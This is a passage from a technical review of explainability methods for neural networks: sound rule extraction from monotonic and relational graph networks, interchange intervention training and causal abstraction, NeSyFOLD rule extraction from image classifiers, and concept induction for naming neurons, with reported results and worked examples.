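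Exact extraction is also possible for DRUM, using rules that can specify "a different person", but the work grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, and extracts sound rules that cover all its predictions on one particular dataset, though the rules may miss predictions on other data. The second replaces the model's sums with maxima, so the model can no longer count. Both procedures finished within three minutes on every benchmark.

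The change to maxima lowered average accuracy across 13 datasets from 70.1 to 61.6 per cent. The loss ranged from zero to 27.5 points on 12 of them, while the restricted model did 2.9 points better on the other, a set of family relations. The ability to count therefore helped only on some datasets.

### What unrestricted networks learn

R-GCN is a popular graph network in which each node adds up its neighbours' numbers, and the weights may be negative. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) examines which rules R-GCN learns when it uses the same encoding as the monotonic network.

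They looked at the output number for each predicate separately. Sometimes the signs of the weights guarantee that added facts can never lower that number. They can then test rules for that predicate much as before, although with sums the test must cover every way variables might stand for the same entity. In other cases, they could prove that adding facts of some kind lowers the number without limit. They call such outputs "unbounded", and no rule for them is sound.

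Suppose an unrestricted network has learned the sister score from above, but also a small negative weight that lowers Cara's score by 0.1 for each club she belongs to. The family graph lists no clubs, so all the predictions are right. If someone adds six memberships, the score falls to 0.4 and the network no longer makes the prediction. A rule with more conditions would not help, because someone can always add more clubs.

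Morris and colleagues used LogInfer, which applies chosen rules to an existing graph and adds the conclusions to the data, so that they would know which rules the networks ought to learn. Some rules had exceptions, of the form "this relation holds unless that one does". They trained R-GCN both in the usual way and with all negative weights set to zero after every training step. The table shows accuracy, and the last column gives the share of the chosen exception-free rules that were sound for the non-negative version.

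| Data and planted rules | R-GCN (%) | Non-negative version (%) | Planted rules sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, one relation implies another | 98.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| WN18RR, the same with many more examples | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98 |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| FB15K-237, one relation implies another | 92.2 | 97.5 | 54 |
| FB15K-237, the same with many more examples | 98.9 | 99.7 | 52 |
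| FB15K-237, symmetry | 94.0 | 98.1 | 91 |
| WN18RR, one relation implies another, plus exceptions | 89.0 | 66.9 | 52 |
| WN18RR, rules with three conditions, plus exceptions | 83.3 | 62.7 | 50 |

Every output of the ordinary R-GCN was unbounded on every dataset. The model had no sound rules, even where most of the true examples followed from simple rules and its accuracy was 99.7 per cent.

When the planted rules had no exceptions, requiring sound rules barely reduced accuracy, and on most of these datasets the restricted network did better. When the rules had exceptions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points. A monotonic network cannot learn "approve steady earners unless they have defaulted", because adding the fact that someone defaulted can never withdraw an approval. It learns the rule without the exception and so predicts too much. The size of the drop is partly due to how the test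 was built. For the first of the two mixed datasets, Morris and colleagues deliberately chose false examples to which an exception applied, and natural data may contain fewer of them.

The non-negative version was more accurate on each of three ordinary benchmarks without planted rules, by 1 to 32 points. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the validation data contained few examples suitable for choosing a threshold. On a measure that needs no threshold, R-GCN was slightly ahead on two of the three benchmarks.

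Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise that sets only small weights to zero, until a chosen share of the outputs can no longer fall when facts are added. On the first mixed set, the mildest version lost 9.5 points of accuracy without making any planted rule sound. A version in which at least half of the outputs could not fall reached 69.6 per cent accuracy, with 30 per cent of the planted rules sound. The fully non-negative version reached 66.9 per cent accuracy, with 52 per cent of the rules sound, so most of the loss in accuracy came before many of the planted rules became sound.

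These results don't show how much the missing soundness matters in practice. Soundness covers all possible data, including a graph in which Cara belongs to a thousand clubs, so R-GCN may still follow simple rules on every graph it is likely to process. Those rules would then have high fidelity. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, by Raj and Mileo, reports that researchers commonly judge extracted rules by fidelity, as NeSyFOLD's developers do for image classifiers. Morris and colleagues name weaker definitions of soundness as future work. A bank that has to promise that a rule will hold for every future applicant still needs the strict definition.

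A large number of sound rules is also not a merit in itself. If a network predicted every possible fact, every rule would be sound, but the rules would not explain anything.

### Extensions and place among the eight cases

Later work has extended the guarantees to more kinds of network. Morris and colleagues describe a 2023 extension by Tena Cucala and co-authors that allows sums as well as maxima, provided the rules can state that two entities are different. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) covers networks that score a pair using the lists of its two entities. Such a network needs no node for the pair, so it can also score the pair of Ann and Dan.

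*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) deals with networks that average over neighbours. An average can fall when the graph gains a fact, even if all weights are positive. If Ann has a daughter and a son, half of her children are female, but adding a second son to the graph lowers the share to a third. The paper keeps the weights non-negative, so that only averaging can make a prediction disappear, and extracts sound rules under that condition.

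The full rule set of a monotonic network is a global explanation, and the rule constructed for one prediction is a local one. The method is model-specific. The original proof would fail if the network used sums instead of maxima.

The stage is harder to name because extraction takes place after training and leaves the network unchanged, which makes it post-hoc, but the rules match the network only because someone restricted its architecture beforehand. Michel–Delétie and Sarker mention approaches between the two stages, which train a system to be easier to interpret without fundamentally altering its structure. Setting the negative weights of R-GCN to zero fits that description well.

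Wang and colleagues call rules "faithful" if they are sound and complete. This describes the network's outputs, which it still computes by multiplying and adding numbers. If two rules each suffice for a prediction, the rule set doesn't show how much each contributed to the score. But the match covers everything from the input facts to the answer, which no earlier case achieved. This is possible because the input already consists of symbols whose meanings people have fixed.

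## Interchange intervention training: making a network follow a causal model

The rules of a monotonic graph network match its outputs, but they don't necessarily describe the steps that produce those outputs. In interchange intervention training, which targets those steps, people write a short program for a task and then train an ordinary network until some of its internal states behave like the program's variables. The program is the explanation, and a test measures how well it fits the network.

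### A program and a test

In this setting, a causal model is a small program with named variables that depend on one another in a fixed order. A program for adding three numbers could be

S = a + b

output = S + c

where S is an intermediate variable. The program also determines what happens if someone overrides S. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the output is 6. If someone sets S to 9 and leaves c alone, the output is 12.

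Now take two networks that each have two hidden units, u and v, and output u + v.

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | a + b | c |
| Network 2 | a | b + c |

Both networks always give the right sum, so comparing their outputs on ordinary inputs cannot tell them apart, but an interchange intervention can. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The tester runs the network on the source and records the state of the units that should hold S. The tester then runs the network on the base, overwrites those units with the recorded state, and lets the rest of the computation continue.

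Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and u should hold S. The program takes S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so it outputs 12. Network 1 has u = 9 and v = 3, and also outputs 12. Network 2 has u = 4 and v = 5 and outputs 9, so its unit u doesn't hold S.

One pair of inputs isn't enough, because Network 2 passes whenever the base and the source have the same b. With random digits, this happens for one pair in ten. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network and the program give the same output after a swap. It is 100 per cent for Network 1 and 10 per cent for Network 2.

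An alignment Π assigns a set of units Π(V) to each variable V. The program is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every variable and every pair of inputs,

program(base, with V from source) = network(base, with Π(V) from source)

The units don't have to store the variable's value itself. A unit that holds 2(a + b) passes if the next layer halves it. A variable can also involve several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which one unit computes max(0, x − y) and another max(0, y − x). Both are zero if x equals y, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The variable "x equals y" therefore corresponds to whether the two units are equal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each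 variable is represented, so the alignment is an essential part of the claim.

### Training for agreement

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + Σ Loss(program's output after a swap, network's output after the same swap)

The sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs. Network 2 has a task loss of zero, so ordinary training would not change it, but the added term penalises it for giving 9 instead of 12. The correction passes back through both runs because the swapped state came from the source run. Weights that feed into the swapped units therefore receive two adjustments.

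The paper's smallest example is a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are 0 or 1. Its hidden units are 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. This is correct for all four inputs. In the program, one variable holds p and the other holds q, and each is aligned with one hidden unit.

Suppose we copy the first unit from a source with p = 1, q = 0 into a base with p = 0, q = 1. The program now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.5 from the base, which add to only 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, giving an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent. Ordinary training would not expose this fault, because no real input produces the states 0.45 and 0.5 together. A single update on this swap raised the main weights to about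 0.50 and 0.55 and made smaller changes elsewhere, and all 32 swaps then succeeded.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the added loss is zero over all pairs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Large networks rarely reach zero loss, and nobody can test every pair, so in practice the evidence for abstraction is the network's accuracy on a sample of swaps.

### Results on three tasks

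Geiger and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with two other ways of using the same program. In multi-task training, small classifiers predict each variable from its aligned units, which trains the network to store the variable there but doesn't require the network to use it. Data augmentation combines pieces of existing inputs into new ones and labels them with the program.

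In the first task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The program has one variable for each digit, and Geiger and colleagues aligned these variables with the four quadrants of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network. They removed all grids with certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, from the training data and tested the network on those grids.

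| Training | Right answers, test (%) | Swaps that agree, training (%) | Swaps that agree, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Interchange + multi-task | 96.0 | 99.1 | 96.6 |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |

All versions got at least 99 per cent of the training grids right. The full method also swaps internal states between positions, so the state for a 2 at the bottom left can end up at the top right, where no training image has a 2. Without these swaps, accuracy on the test grids was close to zero (last row). Data augmentation, which moves the images themselves in the same way, did nearly as well as interchange training. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore seems to come from training the network on the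 missing combinations, and only a few points from doing so with internal states.

The last row also shows that a program may describe a network very well on its training inputs but badly on others. The network in that row agreed with the program on 99.5 per cent of swaps between training inputs, but on only 16.9 per cent of swaps between test inputs.

The second task is to follow commands such as "walk to the small red circle" in a grid world. The program has variables for the target's size, colour and shape, and for its horizontal and vertical distance. Geiger and colleagues assigned 25 numbers each to size, colour and shape, from a list of 75 in the part of the network that reads the command. They divided another list of 100 numbers between the two distances. Each test contains something missing from training. The table shows the share of action sequences that were entirely correct. Its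 last column shows the share of swaps that agreed with the program under the combined method.

| Missing from training | Ordinary (%) | Multi-task (%) | Interchange (%) | Both (%) | Swaps that agree, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 | 70.7 |
| Small cylinders | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
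| More than 10 actions | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 8.5 |

Combining the two methods gave the best results on every test. But for south-westerly targets and long routes, even the best network matched the program on only about a tenth of the swaps. In those cases, a user would learn little about what the network does from reading the program.

The third task gives the strongest evidence that the method helps interpretability, because it shows that two networks can be equally accurate while only one follows the program. The language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The program first computes the relation between the two verb phrases, then uses it to compute the relation between the sentences. Data augmentation alone gave perfect answers, but very few of the swaps matched the program. Interchange training achieved nearly 100 per cent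 on both measures when the variable was in the sixth layer or later.

The method requires more preparation than these figures show. Someone has to write the program, which needs the true value of each intermediate variable. It can calculate a + b from the inputs, but for the grid task it needed a label for every handwritten digit. DeepProbLog, by contrast, learned digits from sums alone. Someone also has to choose the alignment. Early layers worked for the image network and later ones did not, while BERT needed the later layers. Geiger and colleagues found that the choice substantially affected performance and generalisation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different alignments can lead to different results.

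### Why the method is hard to classify

Michel–Delétie and Sarker list the method's scope as global, since the program describes the whole model. They label its stage and model dependence "ambiguous", which is also reasonable.

Interchange intervention training shapes the network to fit the explanation, so the explanation isn't simply post-hoc. It isn't built in as it is in DeepProbLog either, because the finished network has an ordinary architecture and never runs the program. The user receives a claim about internal states, for example that 25 particular numbers represent the target's colour, and a measurement of how often that claim held. Anyone with access to the network can repeat the test. Training with a rule penalty, by contrast, may leave no readable explanation in the finished network.

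The same loss worked for an image network, a command-following network and a language model, and *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on networks, supports this kind of training. But the method depends much more on the model than methods that only query it, because each network needs its own alignment, access to its internal states and new training.

### Searching for a program in a trained network

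Owners of existing networks may not want to retrain them. The same test can still be applied if someone can find a suitable alignment between the causal model's variables and the network's units, which is difficult because a variable may not have units of its own.

Suppose a third network for adding a, b and c has the units

u = 2(a + b) + c

v = (a + b) − 2c

and outputs (3u − v)/5, which is always the right sum. Neither unit holds a + b. For the earlier base and source, copying u gives 15 and copying v gives 6, but the program gives 12. However, 2u + v is always 5(a + b), and u − 2v is always 5c. The tester can therefore take 2u + v = 45 from the source and u − 2v = 15 from the base. Converting back gives u = 21 and v = 3, and the network outputs (63 − 3)/5 = 12. The variable S was there, but in a direction that runs across both units.

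Geiger and other researchers developed distributed alignment search, which looks for such directions automatically. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the units into new coordinates. The method swaps some of these coordinates, applies the map in reverse, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the outputs match the program's. In the original version, the map could only rotate the axes, which is a linear operation.

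A network can pass the test for more than one program. Suppose its hidden layer copies a, b and c, and its last layer adds them. One rotation of the hidden layer can isolate a + b, while others can isolate b + c or a + c. All three orders of addition therefore pass the test on every pair of inputs, even though the network adds the three numbers in a single step.

### The objection from flexible maps

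Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, as far as swaps between real inputs can show. The proof has five assumptions:

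- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs lead to different hidden states, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example roughly shows why this works. After the swap, the program outputs 12. If each hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complex map can compute the source's a + b and the base's c by itself. It can then convert the swapped coordinates into any hidden state for which the network outputs 12, such as the one for (4, 4, 4), so the output is right even though the map did the addition.

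Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic. They show that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely satisfy the second before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. But the theorem only proves that a map exists, so training might still fail to find one.

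Their experiments show that it often succeeds. One task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The program uses the order of the names to choose the answer. With a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues found perfect agreement between the program and Pythia language models whose weights were still random. They could also align the program with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. These alignments cannot explain how the networks do the task, because the networks cannot do it. The networks also do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the theorem.

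Not every search succeeded. In a task of judging whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, one of three algorithms stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, so the failure is little evidence that larger maps would also fail.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, agreement under a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas agreement under the most complex map was near-perfect throughout training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the linear maps never increase the length of any vector.

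This reply works only if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in other ways. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps could miss this information, while unrestricted maps find structure everywhere. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they recommend some trade-off between accuracy and complexity, though they know of no principled rule for choosing it.

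Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra unit g that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. Another direction, n, determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Say g is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and n is −1 for both, which leads to "is". A linear map can treat g + n as one coordinate, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. Copying the woman's value into the man's run adds 3 to both g and n, so n becomes 2 and the verb changes to "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. They found such false features in real language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under swaps is necessary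 for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

Another reply is to check whether the alignment still works on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. The same kind of map had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would have missed the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard also recommend studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. They place the dispute in an older philosophical debate about when a physical system implements a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's, but many philosophers came to see this as too lenient because of "triviality arguments".

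The objection that a flexible map could itself compute the program's steps applies mainly to searches in trained networks. In interchange intervention training, people assign particular units to each variable before training starts, so no map is learned. High agreement on new inputs is therefore better evidence that the network follows the program than it would be after a search. However, this is evidence about a network trained to fit the explanation, not about the network people would otherwise have used.

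## NeSyFOLD and concept induction: reading rules and names out of a trained image classifier

In interchange intervention training, people decide what certain units should mean before training. NeSyFOLD and concept induction look for meanings in the units of an already trained image classifier, where none were assigned. NeSyFOLD learns rules that predict the class from a few of the network's units, then names those units. Concept induction only names units, but it uses a much larger vocabulary and tests each name on new images.

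### From filters to true-or-false values

Researchers first applied both methods to convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. Such a network contains filters, small grids of weights that it applies to every part of an image. Each filter produces a map of numbers showing where in the image it responded and how strongly. Filters in early layers respond to lines and colours, while filters in the last convolutional layers often respond to whole objects, such as beds. Further layers turn the last maps into a score for each class.

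Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace those further layers with a logic program, which needs one true-or-false value per filter instead of a map. They square all the numbers in a map, add them up and take the square root, which gives the filter's total response to the image. The filter counts as active if this response exceeds

θ = 0.6 · mean + 0.7 · standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the filter's responses to all training images. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the threshold is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5. Responses of 9.6 and 30 then both count as active, and 9.4 counts as inactive. The original network can use the difference between 9.6 and 30, but the rules cannot, so this step loses information.

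### A rule with an exception

The result is a table with a row for each training image and a column for each filter. The FOLD-SE-M algorithm learns rules from this table. Its rules combine a default with an exception, as in "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". It first looks for conditions that hold for many images of one class and few images of the others. If the resulting rule still covers images of other classes, the algorithm learns a second rule that picks out those images as exceptions. The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the class.

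In a 2023 workshop version, also called *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta print a list of this kind for photographs of desert roads, driveways and forest roads. It begins:

1. IF trees2 AND NOT house4 AND NOT exception1 THEN forest road
2. IF house5_building2 THEN driveway
3. IF NOT trees1 AND NOT exception2 THEN desert road

The first exception has its own rule:

- IF house3_building1 AND NOT trees3 THEN exception1

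Each name stands for one filter, and the numbers distinguish filters that received the same name.

If an image activates trees2 and trees3 but not house4, it meets the first two conditions of rule 1. The exception requires trees3 to be inactive, so it doesn't apply, and the program classifies the image as a forest road. An interpreter called s(CASP) can print this derivation for the user. If trees3 is instead inactive, and house3_building1 and house5_building2 are both active, the exception applies, rule 1 fails, and rule 2 classifies the image as a driveway.

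Rule 1 is looser than Padalkar and colleagues' translation, "trees and no houses or buildings". It can still apply when house3_building1 is active, as long as trees3 is active too. Another rule requires trees3 to be active and trees2 to be inactive, which in plain words would be "trees and no trees", because the filters' names don't express the differences that the program depends on.

### Fidelity and the size of the rule set

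Padalkar and colleagues tested the method with VGG16, a convolutional network, on photographs of places and German traffic signs. The table shows averages over five runs, and its last column gives the total number of conditions in all the rules.

| Classes | Network accuracy (%) | Accuracy with rules (%) | Fidelity (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97 | 92 | 93 | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94 | 84 | 85 | 49 |
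| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 92 | 94 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 79 | 83 | 60 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85 | 64 | 67 | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70 | 42 | 46 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 | 75 | 418 |

For the rooms, fidelity fell with every increase in the number of classes. The number of rules rose from 12 for two kinds of room to 52 for five, and was 134 for the traffic signs. With ten kinds of room, the rules' predictions differed from the network's on more than half of the images, even though Padalkar and colleagues had made the task easier by learning them only from the tenth of the images in each class that the network classified most confidently. In the workshop version, which doesn't mention this selection, fidelity for ten kinds of room was only 23 per cent and varied widely between runs.

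The number of classes is not the only cause. In the workshop version, fidelity for the ten handwritten digits of MNIST was 91 per cent, although with 90 rules. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that photographs of rooms contain fewer distinct edges, and that the filters therefore learn poor representations.

Most of the results also improved on those of an earlier system, *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), which had already shown that a logic program can approximate the filters of a convolutional network. NeSyFOLD's rule sets are shorter on every dataset in the table. For the traffic signs, for example, its rule set has 418 conditions, compared with ERIC's 626. Both systems have published fidelity figures for five of these datasets, and NeSyFOLD's are 2 to 7 percentage points higher. On MNIST, however, its fidelity was 2 points lower.

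For a given network, a shorter rule set is usually less accurate. FOLD-SE-M has a setting for the minimum number of training images a rule must cover, and raising it removes the rules for unusual images. The road rules quoted above come from a set that had 8 rules and 16 conditions and was 83 per cent accurate. The averages for the same three classes were 20 rules, 45 conditions and 86 per cent. A printed set for three kinds of room had 9 rules and was 80 per cent accurate, against averages of 21 rules and 84 per cent. These are single examples, and they give accuracy instead of fidelity, but the two measures never differed by more than four percentage points in the main experiments.

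How short a rule set has to be depends on its use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that people's ability to understand a rule-based model drops dramatically as the number of conditions grows. Padalkar and colleagues argue that a long list is less of a problem for someone examining a single prediction, because the printed derivation contains only the rule that applied. This is only partly true of an ordered list, because the fiftieth rule applies only if the first 49 have failed, and the reasons they failed are also part of the explanation.

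Low fidelity matters most if the rules are meant to explain the original network after the fact, because they are then only as reliable as their fidelity, and nothing guarantees that they are sound. Padalkar and colleagues also propose using the filters and the rules together as a new classifier. The rules are then a built-in explanation, because they determine every answer, but the new classifier is less accurate than the original network, by 5 points for two kinds of room and 28 points for ten.

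### Elite BackProp: preparing a network for extraction

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi developed Elite BackProp in 2021 to train networks in which only a few filters respond strongly to each class. It adds a penalty to the training loss that, for each class, strengthens a fixed number of "elite" filters already likely to respond to that class and weakens the others. Padalkar and colleagues used 5 elite filters for the smaller datasets and 20 for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. The rule learner then has fewer relevant filters to choose from, and turning their responses into true-or-false values loses less information.

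Retraining with this penalty shrank the average rule set from 120 conditions to 36 and raised average fidelity from 78 to 80 per cent. For five kinds of room, the number of conditions fell from 131 to 30 and fidelity rose from 67 to 70 per cent. The largest gain in fidelity, from 75 to 85 per cent on the traffic signs, is uncertain because the result varied by 13 points between runs. Fidelity fell slightly on both sets of outdoor scenes.

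The trade-off between fidelity and size therefore applies to a particular network, and a different network can be better on both. But the rules then describe the retrained network, so they don't explain how the original classifier works. The rules still come from a separate step after training, which makes the method post-hoc. But its success depends on training that prepared the network for that step, so neither "built-in" nor "after-the-fact" fully describes it.

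### Naming the filters

To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images to which the filter responded most strongly and keeps only the regions where it responded. The images come from ADE20K, a collection in which people have labeled each pixel with the object it belongs to. NeSyFOLD calculates each object's share of the remaining pixels in each image and adds up these shares over the ten images to get the object's score. The filter gets the name of the object with the highest score, plus any others within a chosen margin. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1".

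Such double names are necessary because many filters respond to several things. One filter in the workshop version is called "countertop1_toilet1_sink1". Readers can't tell from the name whether the filter responds to any of the three objects or only to all three together. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes research that replaces such lists with logical descriptions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It also describes evidence that a combination of filters often represents a concept better than any single filter does.

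Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand. For correctly classified test images, they looked at the active filters in the rule that had applied, and counted a success if at least one object in a filter's name was visible in the region where the filter responded. Wider margins led to more successes, but also to longer names, which are easier to match. The result for Elite BackProp is more convincing, since its filters had shorter names and still matched them more often. The researchers left out misclassified images, where a misleading name could do the most harm, and inactive filters, although many rules depend on a filter being inactive.

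In another experiment, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote the rule "beach if sand and water" by hand. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 photographs of beaches, a class the network had never seen, so the filters had learned something useful beyond their original task. But the test contained only beaches, so it doesn't show how often the rule would misclassify a sandy lake shore as a beach.

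### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have overtaken convolutional networks in much of image recognition, but they are harder to read in this way. They divide an image into patches and combine information from all patches in every layer, so they have no filters tied to local patterns. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) adapted the method by replacing the transformer's last layer with 128 new units. During training, one penalty gives images of the same class similar patterns of activity in these units, another pushes each unit's value close to 0 or 1, and a third keeps most units inactive. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded values, as before.

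The resulting system, NeSyViT, was more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer on every dataset of place photographs. When classifying ten kinds of room, it reached 94 per cent accuracy with 14 conditions, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary transformer. On the traffic signs, it reached 98 per cent with 51 conditions, one point below the ordinary transformer. Across all seven datasets, it gained about 5 points on average. NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, by contrast, was on average about 12 points less accurate than its original network according to the 2024 figures, though Padalkar and Gupta put the loss at 10.

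It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the rules, because the two transformers had different training losses and Padalkar and Gupta did not test the new units with an ordinary last layer. They also do not report fidelity, which would mean little here because the rules are the system's last step. NeSyViT's explanations are therefore built in, although they come from the same rule learner as NeSyFOLD's.

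The short rules have a less attractive side, which the rules for the ten rooms make clear. Two of the units received the names "bed1" and "bed2". If we take the order of the rules into account and assume that no other rule applies first, these two units separate three classes:

| Unit 14 ("bed1") | Unit 83 ("bed2") | Class |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | bedroom |
| active | active | home office |
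| inactive | active | waiting room |

People would not describe a home office as a room with two kinds of bed, so the units seem to work as a code for the class, which the first penalty encourages. If the network has already sorted the images by class before the rules apply, one short rule per class is enough, but it reveals little about how the network recognised the room. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names are misleading and recommend looking at the image regions each unit responds to. They also mention VisionLogic, another 2025 system, which uses causal tests to connect the units of vision models to visual concepts.

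### Concept induction: searching for a description

NeSyFOLD can only use names that someone has marked in the images. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) instead search for names in a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories. The hierarchy records which categories belong to which others, so the search can choose a more general or more specific name.

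Concept induction takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a body of background knowledge. It looks for a description that follows from the background knowledge for every example in P and for none in N. When no perfect description exists, it returns the best approximations. Dalal and colleagues scored a description by its coverage:

coverage = (examples in P that fit + examples in N that don't fit) / all examples in P and N

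They applied this to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. They examined each of the 64 neurons in one of its late layers, using 1,370 images from ADE20K. For each neuron, P contained the images that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and N those that activated it to at most 20 per cent. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. Its best description was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

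High coverage alone is weak evidence, because N can be much larger than P. If 10 images activate a neuron strongly and 990 hardly at all, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 990/1,000, or 0.99. Every neuron that responded at all got a description with a coverage above 0.96. Some of the images in P for neuron 1 may not contain a crosswalk. Dalal and colleagues therefore treated the names as hypotheses.

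### Testing the names on new images

To test a name, they searched Google Images for it and ran the images through the network. They considered the name confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the images activated the neuron to at least 80 per cent of its earlier maximum. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 new images (88.7 per cent) reached that level. The table shows this percentage for six neurons, along with the percentage of images for all the other names that activated the same neuron as strongly.

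| Neuron | Name | Images for this name (%) | Images for other names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5 | 16.4 |
| 1 | crosswalk | 88.7 | 28.9 |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99.4 | 54.9 |
| 43 | central reservation | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| 46 | casserole | 45.2 | 36.4 |
| 58 | plank and casserole | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Names for 20 of the 64 neurons (31 per cent) passed the test on new images. This share would be higher if it excluded the neurons that responded to no images. The test was essential because the description for neuron 58 failed it completely despite a coverage of 0.998.

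But the criterion for passing does not take the last column into account. The name "central reservation" counts as confirmed even though the neuron also responds strongly to 85 per cent of the other images, so its activity is almost no evidence that an image contains a central reservation. The names for neurons 1 and 41 are much more informative.

Dalal and colleagues addressed this by setting aside a fifth of the images found for each name. They used these images to test statistically whether a neuron responds more strongly to images for its own name than to images for the other names. They conclude that the names are meaningful and reliably explain the neurons' activity. However, a neuron that passes this test can still respond to many other things, so passing does not show that its name is a complete description.

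### Names from CLIP and GPT-4

Other methods name neurons without using images with marked objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, the model that scores how well an image fits a phrase. It scores every test image against each word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words, and records how strongly each image activates the neuron. It then gives the neuron the word whose scores rise and fall most closely with the neuron's activation.

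Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and with names proposed by GPT-4. They conclude that concept induction has an edge in both quality and measured performance. Counting confirmed names would be a poor way to rank such methods, because broad names such as "building" can meet the 2023 criterion more easily than precise ones.

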